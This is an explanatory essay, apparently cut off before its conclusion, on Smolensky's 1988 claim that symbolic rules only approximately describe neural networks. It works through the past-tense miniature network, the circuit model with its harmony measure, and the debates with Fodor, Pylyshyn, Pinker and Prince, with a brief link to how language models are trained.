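# Rules and goals as approximate descriptions of neural networks: Smolensky's 1988 thesis and its bearing on learned goals

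## Networks, symbols and levels of description

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of differing strength. These networks can recognise faces and translate and write text, and they learn to do this from examples, without a programmer spelling out the steps. People explaining what a network does rarely mention its numbers, and instead say, for example, that it has learned a rule of grammar or is trying to win a game.

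Cognitive scientists have long asked how literally to take such explanations. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) argued that symbolic rules describe a network only approximately, and that exact laws hold only for its units and connections. His subject was connectionism, which models the human mind with neural networks. The AI systems now in wide use are neural networks too, and people speak of their goals and values much as they spoke then of rules.

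### A network small enough to follow by hand

Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a number called its weight, which may be positive or negative. A unit's net input is the sum of the activations of the units that feed it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. In some networks a higher net input makes the unit more active; in others, where chance plays a part, it makes the unit more likely to switch on.

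In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland built a small network of this second sort to show how their larger model worked. It has eight input units and eight output units, each set numbered 1 to 8, and every input connects to every output, which makes 64 weights. Each unit is either on or off. Every input pattern has three units on: one from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8. Under what they called the "rule of 78", the correct output keeps the first two and swaps 7 and 8, so 2 4 7 should give 2 4 8, and 1 6 8 should give 1 6 7. They made one of the 18 possible inputs an exception, as English does with verbs like "go": 1 4 7 had to give 1 4 7.

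The chance that an output unit switches on is

1 / (1 + e^(−net/T))

where *net* is its net input and T, the "temperature", sets how much randomness there is. With T at 15, a net input of +45 switches the unit on about 95% of the time, and one of −45 about 5% of the time.

The weights start at zero. At each training step, the network receives an input, its output units switch on or off, and each output is compared with the correct answer. If a unit stayed off when it should have come on, training adds 1 to its weight from every active input. If it came on when it should have stayed off, training subtracts 1 from those weights. Correct outputs cause no change. This procedure is enough to encode the swap in the weights. Input 8 is on only when output 7 should be on, so the weight between them can rise but never fall. In the regular cases, errors can only lower the weight from input 7 to output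 7.

The network was first trained on only two pairs, one regular and the exception, 20 times each. Each output unit was then right close to 90% of the time. Nothing in those two pairs showed which was the exception. The network was then trained on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds it had learned the regular swap and was applying it to 1 4 7 too, which it now got wrong more often than before. After 40 rounds it was still wrong there more than half the time, and after 500 it got nearly everything right. Rumelhart and McClelland point out that a network with eight inputs can store at most eight unrelated pairs. This one could learn 18 only because most of them share a pattern.

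One set of weights can hold both the regularity and the exception. The weights in this example are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not values from the simulation. Output unit 7 has a weight of +90 from input 1, +90 from input 4, −135 from input 7, +135 from input 8, and zero from the rest.

| Input | Net input to output unit 7 | Chance that it comes on | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
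| 3 5 7 | −135 | almost none | off |
| 1 5 7 | 90 − 135 = −45 | 5% | off |
| 2 4 7 | 90 − 135 = −45 | 5% | off |
| 1 4 7 | 90 + 90 − 135 = +45 | 95% | on (the exception) |
| 2 5 8 | +135 | almost certain | on |

A conventional program for the same task needs two lines: if the input is 1 4 7, output 1 4 7; otherwise, repeat the first two numbers and swap the last. The program is correct from its first run, and deleting the first line changes only the output for 1 4 7. The network has no equivalent line, and lowering the weights from inputs 1 and 4 alters the sums for every pattern that contains a 1 or a 4. Someone who already knows the rule of 78 can recognize it in such a small set of weights, but no step of the network's computation looks up the rule.

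### Two kinds of constraint and two levels

The program's second line is a hard rule, which applies on its own and without exception to any input other than 1 4 7. The weight of −135 amounts to a preference, "if input 7 is on, output 7 should be off", which holds in most cases but loses when inputs 1 and 4 together outweigh it. Smolensky calls such a preference a soft constraint and treats every connection in a network as one. Soft constraints have consequences only as a whole set, and adding one can overturn a conclusion that the old set supported, whereas a valid deduction from hard rules stays valid however many rules are added.

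The same system therefore has two descriptions, one as a rule that swaps 7 and 8 and the other as 64 weights and their sums. Smolensky's conceptual level is description in the concepts that people consciously use for a task, such as "voltage" or "past tense". His subconceptual level is description in terms of the activations of single units and the weights between them. In the miniature the two levels are similar, since every unit has a number that also appears in the rule. In larger networks they usually differ more. In the past-tense model, the word "go" is a pattern over many units, each of which stands for a fine-grained feature of sound, like roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness. English speakers don't think about verbs in such terms. Each unit is also part of the patterns for many different words, so no single unit stands for "go" or for the past tense.

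The miniature also makes mistakes. Competence is what a system would do under ideal conditions, while performance is what it actually does. If each of the eight output units has a net input of exactly 45 in the right direction, each is right about 95% of the time, but the answer requires all eight to be right, which happens only about two times in three. As the temperature falls towards zero, the errors disappear. The rule of 78, with its exception, therefore describes the network's competence perfectly but its performance rather badly.

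The distinction between competence and performance comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who drew it for grammar. English grammar permits a clause inside a clause inside a clause, but speakers have trouble following such sentences. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, follow the vision researcher David Marr in treating a theory of competence as a statement of which function a system computes. How long the computation takes and how noise or an overloaded memory affects it are questions about the procedure, and don't matter for a theory of competence. The distinction leaves open whether competence is something inside the system. A speaker might have stored rules that fatigue and distraction interfere with. Or there might be no stored rules, and the grammar might describe the state that many soft constraints would settle into under perfect conditions.

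### Exact implementation and approximation

A compiled program shows one way that two descriptions of the same system can be related. A programmer writes in a language such as Pascal, and a compiler translates the program into assembly code, the elementary instructions of a particular processor. The assembly code implements the Pascal program exactly. Anyone who has the Pascal text can therefore work out what the machine will do without reading the assembly code, and if the machine does something else, something is broken.

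For a gas, by contrast, the higher-level description is only approximate. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a quantity of gas without referring to molecules. The pressure comes from countless molecules striking the walls, and the temperature reflects their average energy of motion. Physicists can derive the law from mechanics if they assume that the molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but they cause little error for ordinary air. If the gas is compressed hard, or cooled until it is about to liquefy, the law predicts the wrong pressure. The gas is then outside the law's range of validity, the conditions under which an approximate description predicts well. The molecular account covers both cases and also explains why the simpler law works where it does.

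Smolensky cites the reduction of thermodynamics to mechanics as the kind of explanation he has in mind, and compares symbolic and network models to classical and quantum physics. Rumelhart and McClelland had already used the comparison with quantum physics, crediting Smolensky in a footnote, in a reply to the psychologist Donald Broadbent. Broadbent had argued that their distributed model of memory concerned only the physical implementation and so did not compete with ordinary psychological theories. Rumelhart and McClelland reported that many of their colleagues likened symbolic theories to a Pascal program and networks to the assembly code it compiles into, and questioned why anyone would work at the lower level.

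Their answer was that source and code match exactly because a compiler made them match. Code written directly in assembly need not correspond to any Pascal program, and Pascal programs compile into only a small fraction of possible assembly programs. Nobody compiled the weights of a trained network from a set of rules. This is a good argument against assuming an exact match, but training might still produce weights that follow some set of rules exactly, so the question has to be investigated for each network.

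Most neural networks run as programs on ordinary computers, but this does not make them rule-following systems in the sense relevant here. The argument concerns programs whose symbols stand for things such as verbs or voltages. As Smolensky observes, the symbols in a program that runs a network stand for its activations and weights.

### From the dispute of the 1980s to language models

The argument was heated because a whole research programme depended on it. Symbolic cognitive science, the tradition of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, held that people think by operating on symbols according to rules, roughly as a computer runs a program, and that fluent speakers apply rules of grammar without knowing it. The parallel distributed processing group around Rumelhart and McClelland held that many units working at once could produce the same regular behaviour without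 any stored rules. Rumelhart and McClelland borrowed an analogy from the psychologist Elizabeth Bates, in which a rule describes the regular shape of a honeycomb, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing against each other. They still considered rules a fairly close description of how people speak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, some connectionists accepted that the brain's network implements a symbol processor, while radicals wanted cognitive science to abandon symbolic processing for good. Critics on the symbolic side doubted that networks could master general rules at all.

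One experiment from those years resembles how language models are trained today. Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word in sentences built from a 23-word vocabulary. The sentences could contain several relative clauses, so a verb might have to agree with a singular noun despite several plural nouns in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that his best networks were perfect at identifying which words could come next at each point, even in sentences that were not in the training data.

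Today's language models begin with the same task on an enormous scale. Developers take a network with many layers of units and billions of weights or more, and train it to predict each next word or fragment of a word in a large part of the world's written text. After each batch, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly. No one supplies correct values for the hidden units, which lie between input and output, so what they represent is a product of the training. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing the training on examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and receives a score for each from human raters, a second network that imitates such raters, or an automatic check such as running the code it wrote. The procedure then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring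 answers more likely. Programmers never write a goal into the network as a rule that it must obey. Developers do write down what they want, sometimes at length, but those words reach the model as training material, as a standard for scoring or as text in its input, and what it does with them depends on the weights.

In what sense does a trained network follow rules or have goals? A tax program contains the rules it applies, while a planet moves according to the law of gravitation without containing any rules. A chess program may have a line of code that scores positions, which its programmer can identify as the program's goal, but a language model has only weights adjusted by training.

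## Smolensky's view: rules hold approximately and within limits

According to Smolensky, a neural network follows rules without containing them, as a planet follows the law of gravitation, but the rules people state for the network are only approximately true. He wanted to know how close the approximation is and under what conditions it holds, and he helped build small models in which both questions can be answered.

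His claim covers only intuition, which for him includes perception, practised movement, fluent speech and an expert's immediate sense of an answer. He treats conscious rule-following separately, such as when a student works through a physics problem with a list of equations. The symbolic tradition held that intuition is also rule-following, only unconscious, and that the unconscious rules use much the same concepts as the conscious ones. Smolensky rejects this view and formulates an alternative, but he does not argue that the alternative is correct. He describes his motivation as a "hunch", and he expected a substantial empirical test to be at least ten years away.

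### Three hypotheses about intuition

According to Smolensky's hypothesis 8a, the state of the intuitive system at any moment is a list of numbers giving each unit's activation. An equation determines how the activations change over time, and the weights in that equation are the system's knowledge. If the system learns, a second equation determines how the weights change.

Under hypothesis 8b, the concepts that people consciously use correspond to complicated patterns of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Smolensky argues that a network needs these complicated representations because its operations are very simple. A conventional program can use simple symbols, one per concept, because its operations can be as complicated as the programmer likes. If each unit in a network stood for a single word, and each weight for how closely two words are associated,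 the network might explain why some words come to mind faster than others, but it could not answer questions or judge grammar.

He illustrates 8b with an example that Pylyshyn had proposed in a debate. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee should leave the pattern for coffee. The remainder includes features like brown liquid with curved sides, the shape the cup gives it. Repeating the subtraction with a can, a tree or a man leaves a different remainder each time. The remainders are similar enough to have similar effects, so "coffee" is a useful description of all of them, but no single pattern recurs in every case.

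According to Smolensky's hypothesis 8c, complete, formal and precise descriptions of the intuitive system are generally tractable only at the subconceptual level. A network's equations define only how individual units affect each other. In his account, concepts correspond to patterns of activity across many units, so a law about how one concept affects another must be derived from those equations, usually only approximately.

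The obstacle is nonlinearity. In a linear network, where every activation is just a weighted sum, the patterns provably obey laws of the same form as the units do. But linear networks can't compute much, and in most interesting networks each unit passes its sum through something like a threshold. If a unit turns on when its net input exceeds 1, and the patterns for two concepts each supply 0.6, neither pattern alone turns it on, but the two together do. Describing what each concept does separately would leave out this combined effect.

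Descriptions at the conceptual level can still be good, but Smolensky expects each to fall short in at least one of three ways. It may be incomplete, covering only certain aspects of the processing; informal, describing complex behaviour in qualitative terms; or imprecise, holding only up to some approximation or idealization, as a theory of competence does.

The phrase "generally tractable" in 8c suggests that exact rules might exist but be too hard to work out, and that some networks might be exceptions. Smolensky's one-sentence summary of the three hypotheses is stronger. In it, he writes that the intuitive system "does not admit" a complete, formal and precise description in conceptual terms. Finding an exact set of rules inside a trained network would refute the summary for that network, but not necessarily 8c.

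### What the comparison with physics demands

Smolensky chose the comparison with classical and quantum mechanics because he wanted an example of a theory that is indispensable within its proper domain although its basic objects do not exist. Newtonian mechanics is as well established as any theory in science, and its explanations are indispensable. Taken literally, it is nevertheless false, because it assumes rigid bodies and quantities with definite values, and quantum physics contains neither. Some readers took the comparison as a slight on the symbolic side, which was the opposite of what he meant.

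In *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*, Smolensky (1986) wrote that part of the job of quantum physics is to explain why classical physics works in some cases and breaks down in others. In the 1988 article, Smolensky argues that network theory should likewise establish when symbolic rules are a good approximation, which aspects of behaviour they get right, and why they work there. This standard is demanding because it isn't very informative to call the rules roughly right without specifying where, by how much and why. Smolensky comes close to meeting it in full only for a model of one small electric circuit.

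### A network that answers questions about a circuit

Mary Riley and Smolensky modelled the intuition that lets an expert see at once what a change to a simple circuit will do. The circuit has a battery and two resistors in series. In the test question, the second resistance goes up while the first resistance and the battery's voltage stay the same. This raises the total resistance and lowers the current, so the voltage falls across the first resistor and rises across the second.

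The network has two layers. The lower layer represents changes in seven quantities: the two resistances and their total, the two voltages and their total, and the current. Each quantity has two feature units, one for whether it changes and one for whether the change is an increase, for 14 units in all.

The units in the upper layer are called knowledge atoms. Each atom stands for a small combination of changes that the laws of physics permit, such as "current down, voltage down, resistance up". Five equations govern the circuit. Three are Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance), applied to each resistor and to the whole circuit, and the other two add up the voltages and the resistances. Every equation links three quantities, and each of these can go up, go down or stay the same, so there are 27 combinations per equation. Only 13 are lawful. If both resistances rise, for example,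 the total has to rise, but if one rises and the other falls, the total can rise, fall or stay the same. Only lawful combinations get an atom, one each, so the five equations need 65 atoms. Ohm's law accounts for 39 of these, and the formula itself does not appear anywhere in the network.

To pose a question, the experimenter fixes the feature units for the known quantities. The other feature units start at random and the atoms start inactive. Each unit then updates about 500 times, switching on or off by the same kind of chance rule as in Rumelhart and McClelland's miniature. Active atoms push the features towards their own patterns, and features activate the atoms they match. As the temperature falls from 4.0 to 0.25, the units go from flickering between their values to hardly changing. In 28 of 30 runs the network reached the right answer.

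Smolensky also averaged the 30 runs to see when each quantity settled. Total resistance settled first, followed very closely by the current, then the voltage across the first resistor and finally the voltage across the second. A program that reasons from the equations one step at a time finds the quantities in the same order, because each step uses the result of the previous one. The network has no such steps. Because its fixed units never vary, the atoms consistent with them are the most steadily active, and the quantities in those atoms settle first. Once settled, these quantities act much as the givens did and steady the next ones. At a coarser grain, thousands of tiny parallel decisions therefore look like four inferences in a row. *A learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines* (1985), which describes a close relative of this network, also observes that large systems can look parallel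 or serial depending on the grain of the analysis. Smolensky admits that he has no natural formal definition of when one of the larger decisions happens, so the sequence of four inferences is itself an informal description.

### Harmony

What the updates tend to increase is a quantity that Smolensky calls harmony, a numerical measure of how well a state of the network satisfies all its soft constraints together. The formula in the 1986 chapter is

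H = Σ σ · a · [(r · k)/|k| − κ]

where the sum runs over all the atoms. Here *r* is the list of feature values, each +1 or −1, and *k* is the atom's own pattern, with +1 or −1 for each feature it mentions and 0 for the others. The product *r · k* is the number of features on which the two agree minus the number on which they disagree, and |*k*| is the number of features that the atom mentions. The activation *a* is 1 for an active atom and 0 for an inactive one, and σ is the atom's strength. The constant κ (kappa) sets how good a match must be. Activating an atom raises the harmony only if more than (1 + κ)/2 of its features match.

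The probability of finding the network in a given state is proportional to e^(H/T), where H is the state's harmony and T is the temperature. Smolensky justifies the exponential by considering a network made of two unconnected parts. The network's harmony is the sum of the parts' harmonies. Because the parts don't affect each other, the probability of the whole state should be the product of their separate probabilities. The exponential functions are the only continuous functions that turn sums into products. Physicists use the same law for matter at a given temperature, with low energy in place of high harmony.

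Smolensky can prove from these definitions when the circuit network will obey the laws. No atom includes more than six features, and κ ends at 0.75, so only a perfect match then raises the harmony. The correct answer satisfies all five equations and so perfectly matches five atoms, the most any state can match. Each match adds 0.25, for a total of 1.25, while an answer that breaks one law reaches at most 1.00. By a second theorem, the network ends in a state of maximal harmony if the temperature falls to zero slowly enough. The network therefore always obeys Ohm's law when the question has exactly one right answer and time is unlimited. The two wrong answers in 30 came from runs of limited length.

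This range of validity is derived from the lower level, as the comparison with physics requires. The model is weaker as evidence about minds or trained networks. Riley and Smolensky wrote the lawful combinations into it by hand and gave every atom a strength of 1, so we should expect the laws of circuits to describe its best states. Its features, such as "the current goes up", are ones a physics student would recognise, so the model does little to support 8b. Smolensky gives a procedure for learning the strengths and proves that it finds the right ones if the features are fixed in advance, but he had no such theorem for a network that must also develop its own features. The circuit model shows that rules can describe a network within limits derived from the lower level, but it does not show how often this happens.

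### Ohm's law at different temperatures

In a toy case that is not part of the circuit model, current, resistance and voltage can each only go up or down. Ohm's law then rules out two of the eight patterns: voltage down when the other two go up, and voltage up when the other two go down. Each of the six lawful patterns has one atom of strength 1. An atom's match is (agreements − disagreements)/3 − 0.2, and the atom counts only if its match is positive. Agreement on all three features therefore gives 0.80, agreement on two gives 0.13, and anything less gives 0.

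Suppose that current and resistance both go up. The network has to fill in the voltage.

| Answer | Atoms that count | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage up | one full match, two matches on two features | 0.80 + 0.13 + 0.13 = 1.07 (before rounding the parts) |
| Voltage down | three matches on two features | 0.13 + 0.13 + 0.13 = 0.40 |

The unlawful answer has some harmony because it is close to three lawful patterns. The network gives each answer with probability proportional to e^(H/T), so it breaks Ohm's law in about 0.1% of cases at T = 0.1, 6.5% at T = 0.25 and 34% at T = 1. At very high temperatures the rate approaches one half. The atoms are the same at every temperature, but an observer who saw only the coldest runs would conclude that the network contains Ohm's law, while the hottest runs would show only a mild preference for obeying it.

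The network also needs time. It has to be cold to be reliable, but if it cools too quickly it can freeze in a state that satisfies some of the constraints and miss a better one. Smolensky describes the possible states as a landscape in which height is harmony. The rules of the circuit specify the highest peaks but not the slopes between them, where the network spends most of a run.

### Questions without a proper answer

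A question can also give too little information or too much. If the current rises and the resistance falls, Ohm's law allows the voltage to rise or fall. In the toy case both answers have a harmony of 1.07, and the network gives each half the time. A program that applies rules only when their conditions hold would stop here because no rule applies. Smolensky counts the network's behaviour as an advantage, though that surely depends on the use. The output of a single run doesn't show that the next run might give the opposite answer.

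The difference between soft constraints and hard rules is clearest when the givens are contradictory. When current and resistance are fixed as up and voltage as down, the three atoms that match on two features become active, and the harmony is 0.40, well below that of a lawful state. If a fourth feature is added that no atom includes, such as whether a lamp in the next room is lit, its value does not affect the harmony, so the network has no tendency either way. In the full circuit model, a contradiction may still leave some quantities open, and the best available state is then one that breaks as few laws as possible.

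Given the same facts, a program that reasons by classical logic deduces from the increased current and resistance that the voltage is up. It can then infer that either the voltage is up or the lamp is lit, since the first half is true. But it was also given that the voltage is not up, so it concludes that the lamp is lit. The same steps would prove that the lamp is not lit, or any other statement, because in classical logic everything follows from contradictory premises.

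The contrast is somewhat unfair to the symbolic side. One commentator on Smolensky's article objected that standard symbolic models regularly use forms of reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Programmers can build in such safeguards, and Smolensky does not deny it. He claims that the network needs no extra machinery, because the process that answers good questions also produces the best available answers to bad ones.

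### Rooms

The circuit laws are an imprecise description in Smolensky's sense, since they are exact only under ideal conditions. His example of an informal description comes from work he did with Rumelhart, McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton on how people think about rooms. They asked people to describe imagined rooms using 40 features, such as having a window or containing a toilet. They then used the statistics of the answers to compute the weights of a network with one unit per feature. Given that a room has a ceiling and an oven, the network settles on a room that also has a coffee pot and a coffee cup, but no fireplace or computer.

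A symbolic program would do this with schemata, which are stored bundles of information about kitchens, bathrooms and other rooms, with blanks to fill in and default values for the blanks. The network has no unit for kitchens or bathrooms. Its harmony landscape has a peak at the typical features of each kind of room that people described, such as a bathroom or an office. A bathroom without a bathtub lies distinctly lower than the nearby peak. When the network is close to the bathroom peak, the shape of the landscape there governs what it infers, and it behaves as though it had a bathroom schema with default values and smaller schemata inside it. Smolensky calls such schemata informal and approximate, and allows that one might even call them "merely metaphorical", but he still thinks they are useful for understanding what the network does.

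The 1986 chapter explains why descriptions of this kind should work. A hundred yes-or-no features can combine in about 10^30 ways, and no system could store a probability for each. But the features of a chair depend mostly on one another and little on those of a sofa. If the features fall into ten separate groups of ten, the system needs only 1,024 probabilities for each group, or 10,240 in all. Schemata are a good approximation to the extent that the world's features fall into such groups, with little interaction between them.

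The higher-level description is exact in one case Smolensky considers, a network with only two kinds of atom, one favouring "+" for every feature and the other favouring "−". Each kind can be treated as a single schema whose activation is the average activation of its atoms, and the harmony of any state follows exactly from these averages and the average of the features. If the atoms within a schema differ from one another, as they would for real kitchens, the formula is only approximate. Such averages are extremely reliable in physics because a piece of ordinary matter has around 10^23 particles. A schema has far fewer atoms, and they are not interchangeable as particles are. By Smolensky's own account, schemata therefore describe thinking much less accurately than thermodynamics describes a gas.

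### Memorised rules and trained weights

People do sometimes follow rules, and Smolensky's theory allows for this with two kinds of knowledge, both stored in the connections.

The first is the memorised rule. A network that could already process language could store a sentence such as "if this condition holds, do that" as a pattern of activity. When the condition arises, part of the pattern is present, and the network fills in the rest as it would with any incomplete pattern. It then uses its language abilities to carry out the instruction. Rules stored this way act one at a time because they are retrieved one at a time, and each means the same thing whatever else is in memory. They are also quick to learn, since repeating a sentence a few times is usually enough to memorise it, at least for a while.

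Practice produces the second kind. Each time the network uses its rules to do the task, the ordinary learning procedure adjusts the weights that lead from the problem to the answer. Eventually these weights produce the answer before the network can retrieve the first rule from memory. They can apply thousands of constraints at once, but they take much more experience to acquire, and each weight works only in combination with the others.

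Smolensky uses this to explain why children often say "went" correctly at first and later start saying "goed" or "wented". This would be strange if the child had stored the rule that the past tense of "go" is "went". But the child's early weights produced "went" among a small number of mostly irregular verbs. When the child learns many regular verbs, strong connections begin to pull every verb towards "-ed", and the old weights are no longer enough. Rumelhart and McClelland's miniature network got worse at 1 4 7 in the same way when the regular patterns were introduced.

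The distinction also changes what it means for an expert to have a rule. In a standard symbolic account, experts at circuit problems merge the small steps they took as beginners into larger rules, until a single stored rule covers the whole test question. Smolensky instead treats that rule as a description of what the expert's network can complete in a single cooling, not as something the expert stores. A beginner's network needs several coolings, with a conscious step after each. The network can settle slightly differently when the problem changes slightly, whereas a stored rule either fits the new problem or doesn't. He notes that nobody had yet tested this account in a simulation.

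Smolensky thus expects a symbolic program to match the network closely for conscious rule-following, but only roughly for intuition. Even conscious rule-following depends partly on intuition, because the memory that retrieves a rule works by association and may retrieve one that fits the situation badly. Most of this was still a plan in 1988, and Smolensky concedes that getting a network to represent and carry out verbal instructions was very difficult and that he and his colleagues could not yet do it.

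### The map of positions

In his reply to the commentaries published with the article, Smolensky set out the possible views of how symbolic rules relate to networks. He held the limitivist view, on which symbolic rules are approximately true of a network and become accurate under ideal conditions. The name comes from physics, where a higher-level theory often emerges as certain quantities approach an extreme value. In the circuit model, these quantities are the time available, which grows without limit, and the temperature, which falls to zero.

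| View | Rules at the conceptual level | Laws of units and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativist | folklore | exact for the whole cognitive system |
| Limitivist | approximately correct | exact for the whole cognitive system |
| Revisionist | exactly correct, once revised | exact for the connectionist part of the system |
| Implementationalist | exactly correct | exact, but irrelevant to the cognitive architecture |

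Eliminativists hold that the symbolic account describes nothing real in the network. The version in the table replaces that account with connectionist laws, and another replaces it with an account of the brain's neurons. Implementationalists hold that the symbolic account is exact and complete, and that the network merely carries it out. The philosopher William Bechtel came close to the less familiar revisionist view when he suggested in his commentary that 8c might be true only of the symbolic theories of the day. Research on networks could lead to better theories, in which concepts are temporary, changeable patterns instead of fixed items that the mind stores and retrieves.

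Several commentators saw no middle position. Touretzky read the article as defining the eliminativist stance, while Hanson read it as a strong form of implementationalism. Louise Antony and Joseph Levine argued that Smolensky had to choose between the two. If the structures that symbolic theories describe help cause the network's behavior, then the network implements those theories. If they don't, the theories correctly describe only the inputs and outputs, and their explanations are "fantasy".

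Smolensky argues that if the lower-level theory implies that the higher-level laws hold to a certain degree of approximation in a certain range of circumstances, then those laws genuinely, if approximately, explain what happens in that range. For most events there, they provide the only explanations anyone can actually give. He calls this relation refinement, to distinguish it from implementation, which guarantees that the higher-level laws hold exactly. Refinement also differs from coincidental agreement in inputs and outputs, because a proof, or at least an argument, connects the two levels.

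Smolensky says the comparison with physics shows only that one cannot dismiss this middle position as incoherent. Whether the position fits a particular network depends on the argument connecting the network to the rules. The circuit model has such an argument, including theorems, but its makers designed the network around those rules. For the room model, whose weights came from people's answers, Smolensky shows peaks in the landscape but offers no comparable proof.

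## The view that the rules are exact and the network carries them out

The circuit network obeys Ohm's law because its designers built it around that law. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince thought many networks behaved well for a similar reason. In a commentary on Smolensky's article, they pointed out that modellers often wire networks by hand and tune them until they give the right results. Since units can be connected in any way, the reason for a particular wiring has to come from the higher-level theory. One such reason is that a verb determines the role of its object. Pinker and Prince thought such reasons could be exact, just as an account of the brain in terms of neurons can be exact and isn't a rough version of one in terms of atoms. If a symbolic theory is good enough, they argued, any lower-level account that diverges from it is the flawed approximation.

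The argument is somewhat weaker for networks that learn, since no designer consults a theory to set their weights, but the implementationalist view doesn't need it. The view also doesn't require each symbol to have its own place in the network. John McCarthy, who created the programming language Lisp, wrote in his *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988) that "mere lack of localization doesn't amount to much." He imagined an ordinary computer running Lisp with a holographic memory. No part of that memory corresponds to any one instruction, but the machine can still look items up by address, so the program runs as before.

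McCarthy's example shows that hypothesis 8b, that concepts are patterns over many units, does not by itself support hypothesis 8c, that exact descriptions exist only below the level of concepts. The memory in the example returns exactly the same item every time. To support 8c, Smolensky also needs the patterns to vary with context, as the pattern for coffee does between a cup and a can, or to interact in ways that no simple rule captures.

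### Thoughts with parts

The best-known argument for the implementationalist view is in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observe that connectionists and symbolic theorists both believe in mental states that represent things in the world, and ask how those states are built. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Someone who has memorised a phrase book might be able to say only one of the two sentences, but nobody understands their own language that way. They call this property systematicity, meaning that the ability to think one thought brings with it the ability to think others with related contents.

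In symbolic theories, the thought that John loves Mary is a complex symbol with parts for John, loving and Mary, and its meaning depends on the parts and their arrangement. The thought that Mary loves John has the same parts in a different arrangement, which explains why a mind that can form one can form the other. Inference also depends on structure. A symbolic machine gets from "A and B" to "A" by an operation that applies to any expression of that form, whatever A and B are.

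In a network with one unit for each thought, the unit for "John loves Mary" shares no parts with the unit for "Mary loves John", and a designer could include the first and leave out the second. A connection from the unit for "A and B" to the unit for "A" doesn't link "C and D" to "C", which requires a separate connection. The labels on the units help people read the diagram but don't affect what the units do.

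Spreading each thought over several units doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the units stand for John, loving and Mary, the same three are active for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Some connectionists proposed units for "John as subject" and "Mary as object", which does separate the two thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that "Mary as object" is still the label of a single unit, and that this unit shares only part of its label's spelling with the unit for "Mary as subject".

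Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that connectionists face a dilemma, which McLaughlin (2009) summarizes in *Systematicity redux*. A network that can't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a system of symbols with parts is no alternative to the symbolic theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn readily accepted networks of the second kind as an account of how the brain's hardware carries out symbolic operations.

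Smolensky replied that the argument works only against networks with one unit per concept. He agreed that mental states need parts, but the parts he proposed are patterns that vary with their surroundings and only roughly add up to the whole. The dispute is therefore about whether a system whose parts can explain systematicity must also obey the symbolic rules exactly. Fodor and Pylyshyn rely on the strong premise that cognitive capacities always show these symmetries. The philosopher Georges Rey added in his commentary that people who have once grasped the form of an inference can apply it to an indefinite variety of cases, which doesn't look like a matter of degree.

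The two sides also disagreed about goals. Smolensky had proposed that a system counts as cognitive only if it keeps many goal conditions satisfied across a wide range of environments. A cockroach maintains its supply of food and oxygen almost anywhere, while a river satisfies only the goal of flowing downhill. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that the number of goals depends on how one counts, because a river flowing to the sea must first get halfway there, then halfway again. In their view, people differ from rivers because people have states that represent goals and help cause what they do. Smolensky concedes part of this in his notes, where he writes that a river can even have the goal of carrying messages from one place to another if one picks the places to suit it, though a homing pigeon can do so between many more places.

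### The dispute over the past tense

The English past tense became the main test case. The regular ending follows an exact rule. It is a separate syllable after *t* or *d*, as in "patted", a *d* sound after any other voiced sound, as in "sagged", and a *t* sound after any other voiceless one, as in "sacked". Irregular verbs follow small patterns, like "sing" and "sang", or none, like "go" and "went". Pinker and Prince proposed that speakers have a rule for the regular verbs and a separate memory for the exceptions. Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 model used a single set of weights for both.

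Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, explain how Rumelhart and McClelland's network worked. Words vary in length but the network had a fixed number of units, so Rumelhart and McClelland cut each word into overlapping triples of sounds. With # for the edge of a word, "cat" becomes #ca, cat and at#. They then replaced these with triples of phonetic features, so that similar words would share units. One layer of weights linked the features of the verb to those of its past tense. The output was a collection of features rather than a word, so for each test verb the modellers listed likely candidates, such as "break", "broke", "brake" and "braked", and chose the one whose features came closest to the output.

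They trained the network first on a few common verbs, mostly irregular, and then on a much larger set that was mostly regular. The network then went through the same sequence as children do, from "came" to "comed" and back again. Pinker and Prince objected that the change in the training set caused this sequence, and that the proportion of regular verbs children hear does not change in this way. In their account, the child first memorises past tenses and then forms a rule general enough to apply to "go". "Went" wins in the end because another principle gives a specific entry priority over a general rule. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman later observed that many irregular verbs go back and forth between right and wrong forms, each at its own rate. Neither a sudden change of input nor a new rule predicts this by itself.

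The model did badly on verbs outside its training set, and some of its errors were strange. It could produce "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour", whereas children rarely make blending errors such as "camed". Pinker and Prince traced the model's blends to the way it stored words. Given "sing", it could activate features of "sang", "sung" and "singed" at once, and it had no mechanism for settling on one of them.

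The triples also caused problems. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight", but both words break down into the same five triples, so the model could not distinguish them. "Slit" and "silt" have no triple in common, although they contain the same sounds. The model could also learn to form a past tense by reversing a verb's sounds, which no language does, as easily as by adding *d*.

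Two further objections do not depend on the triples. First, "ring" and "wring" sound the same but have the past tenses "rang" and "wrung", so a network that receives only the sound of a verb has no basis for treating them differently. Second, verbs made from nouns take the regular ending however much they sound like irregular verbs. Hockey commentators say that a player "high-sticked" an opponent, never "high-stuck", because the verb comes from the noun "stick". Pinker and Prince argued that adding the regular ending in such cases requires a mechanism that can ignore similarity altogether.

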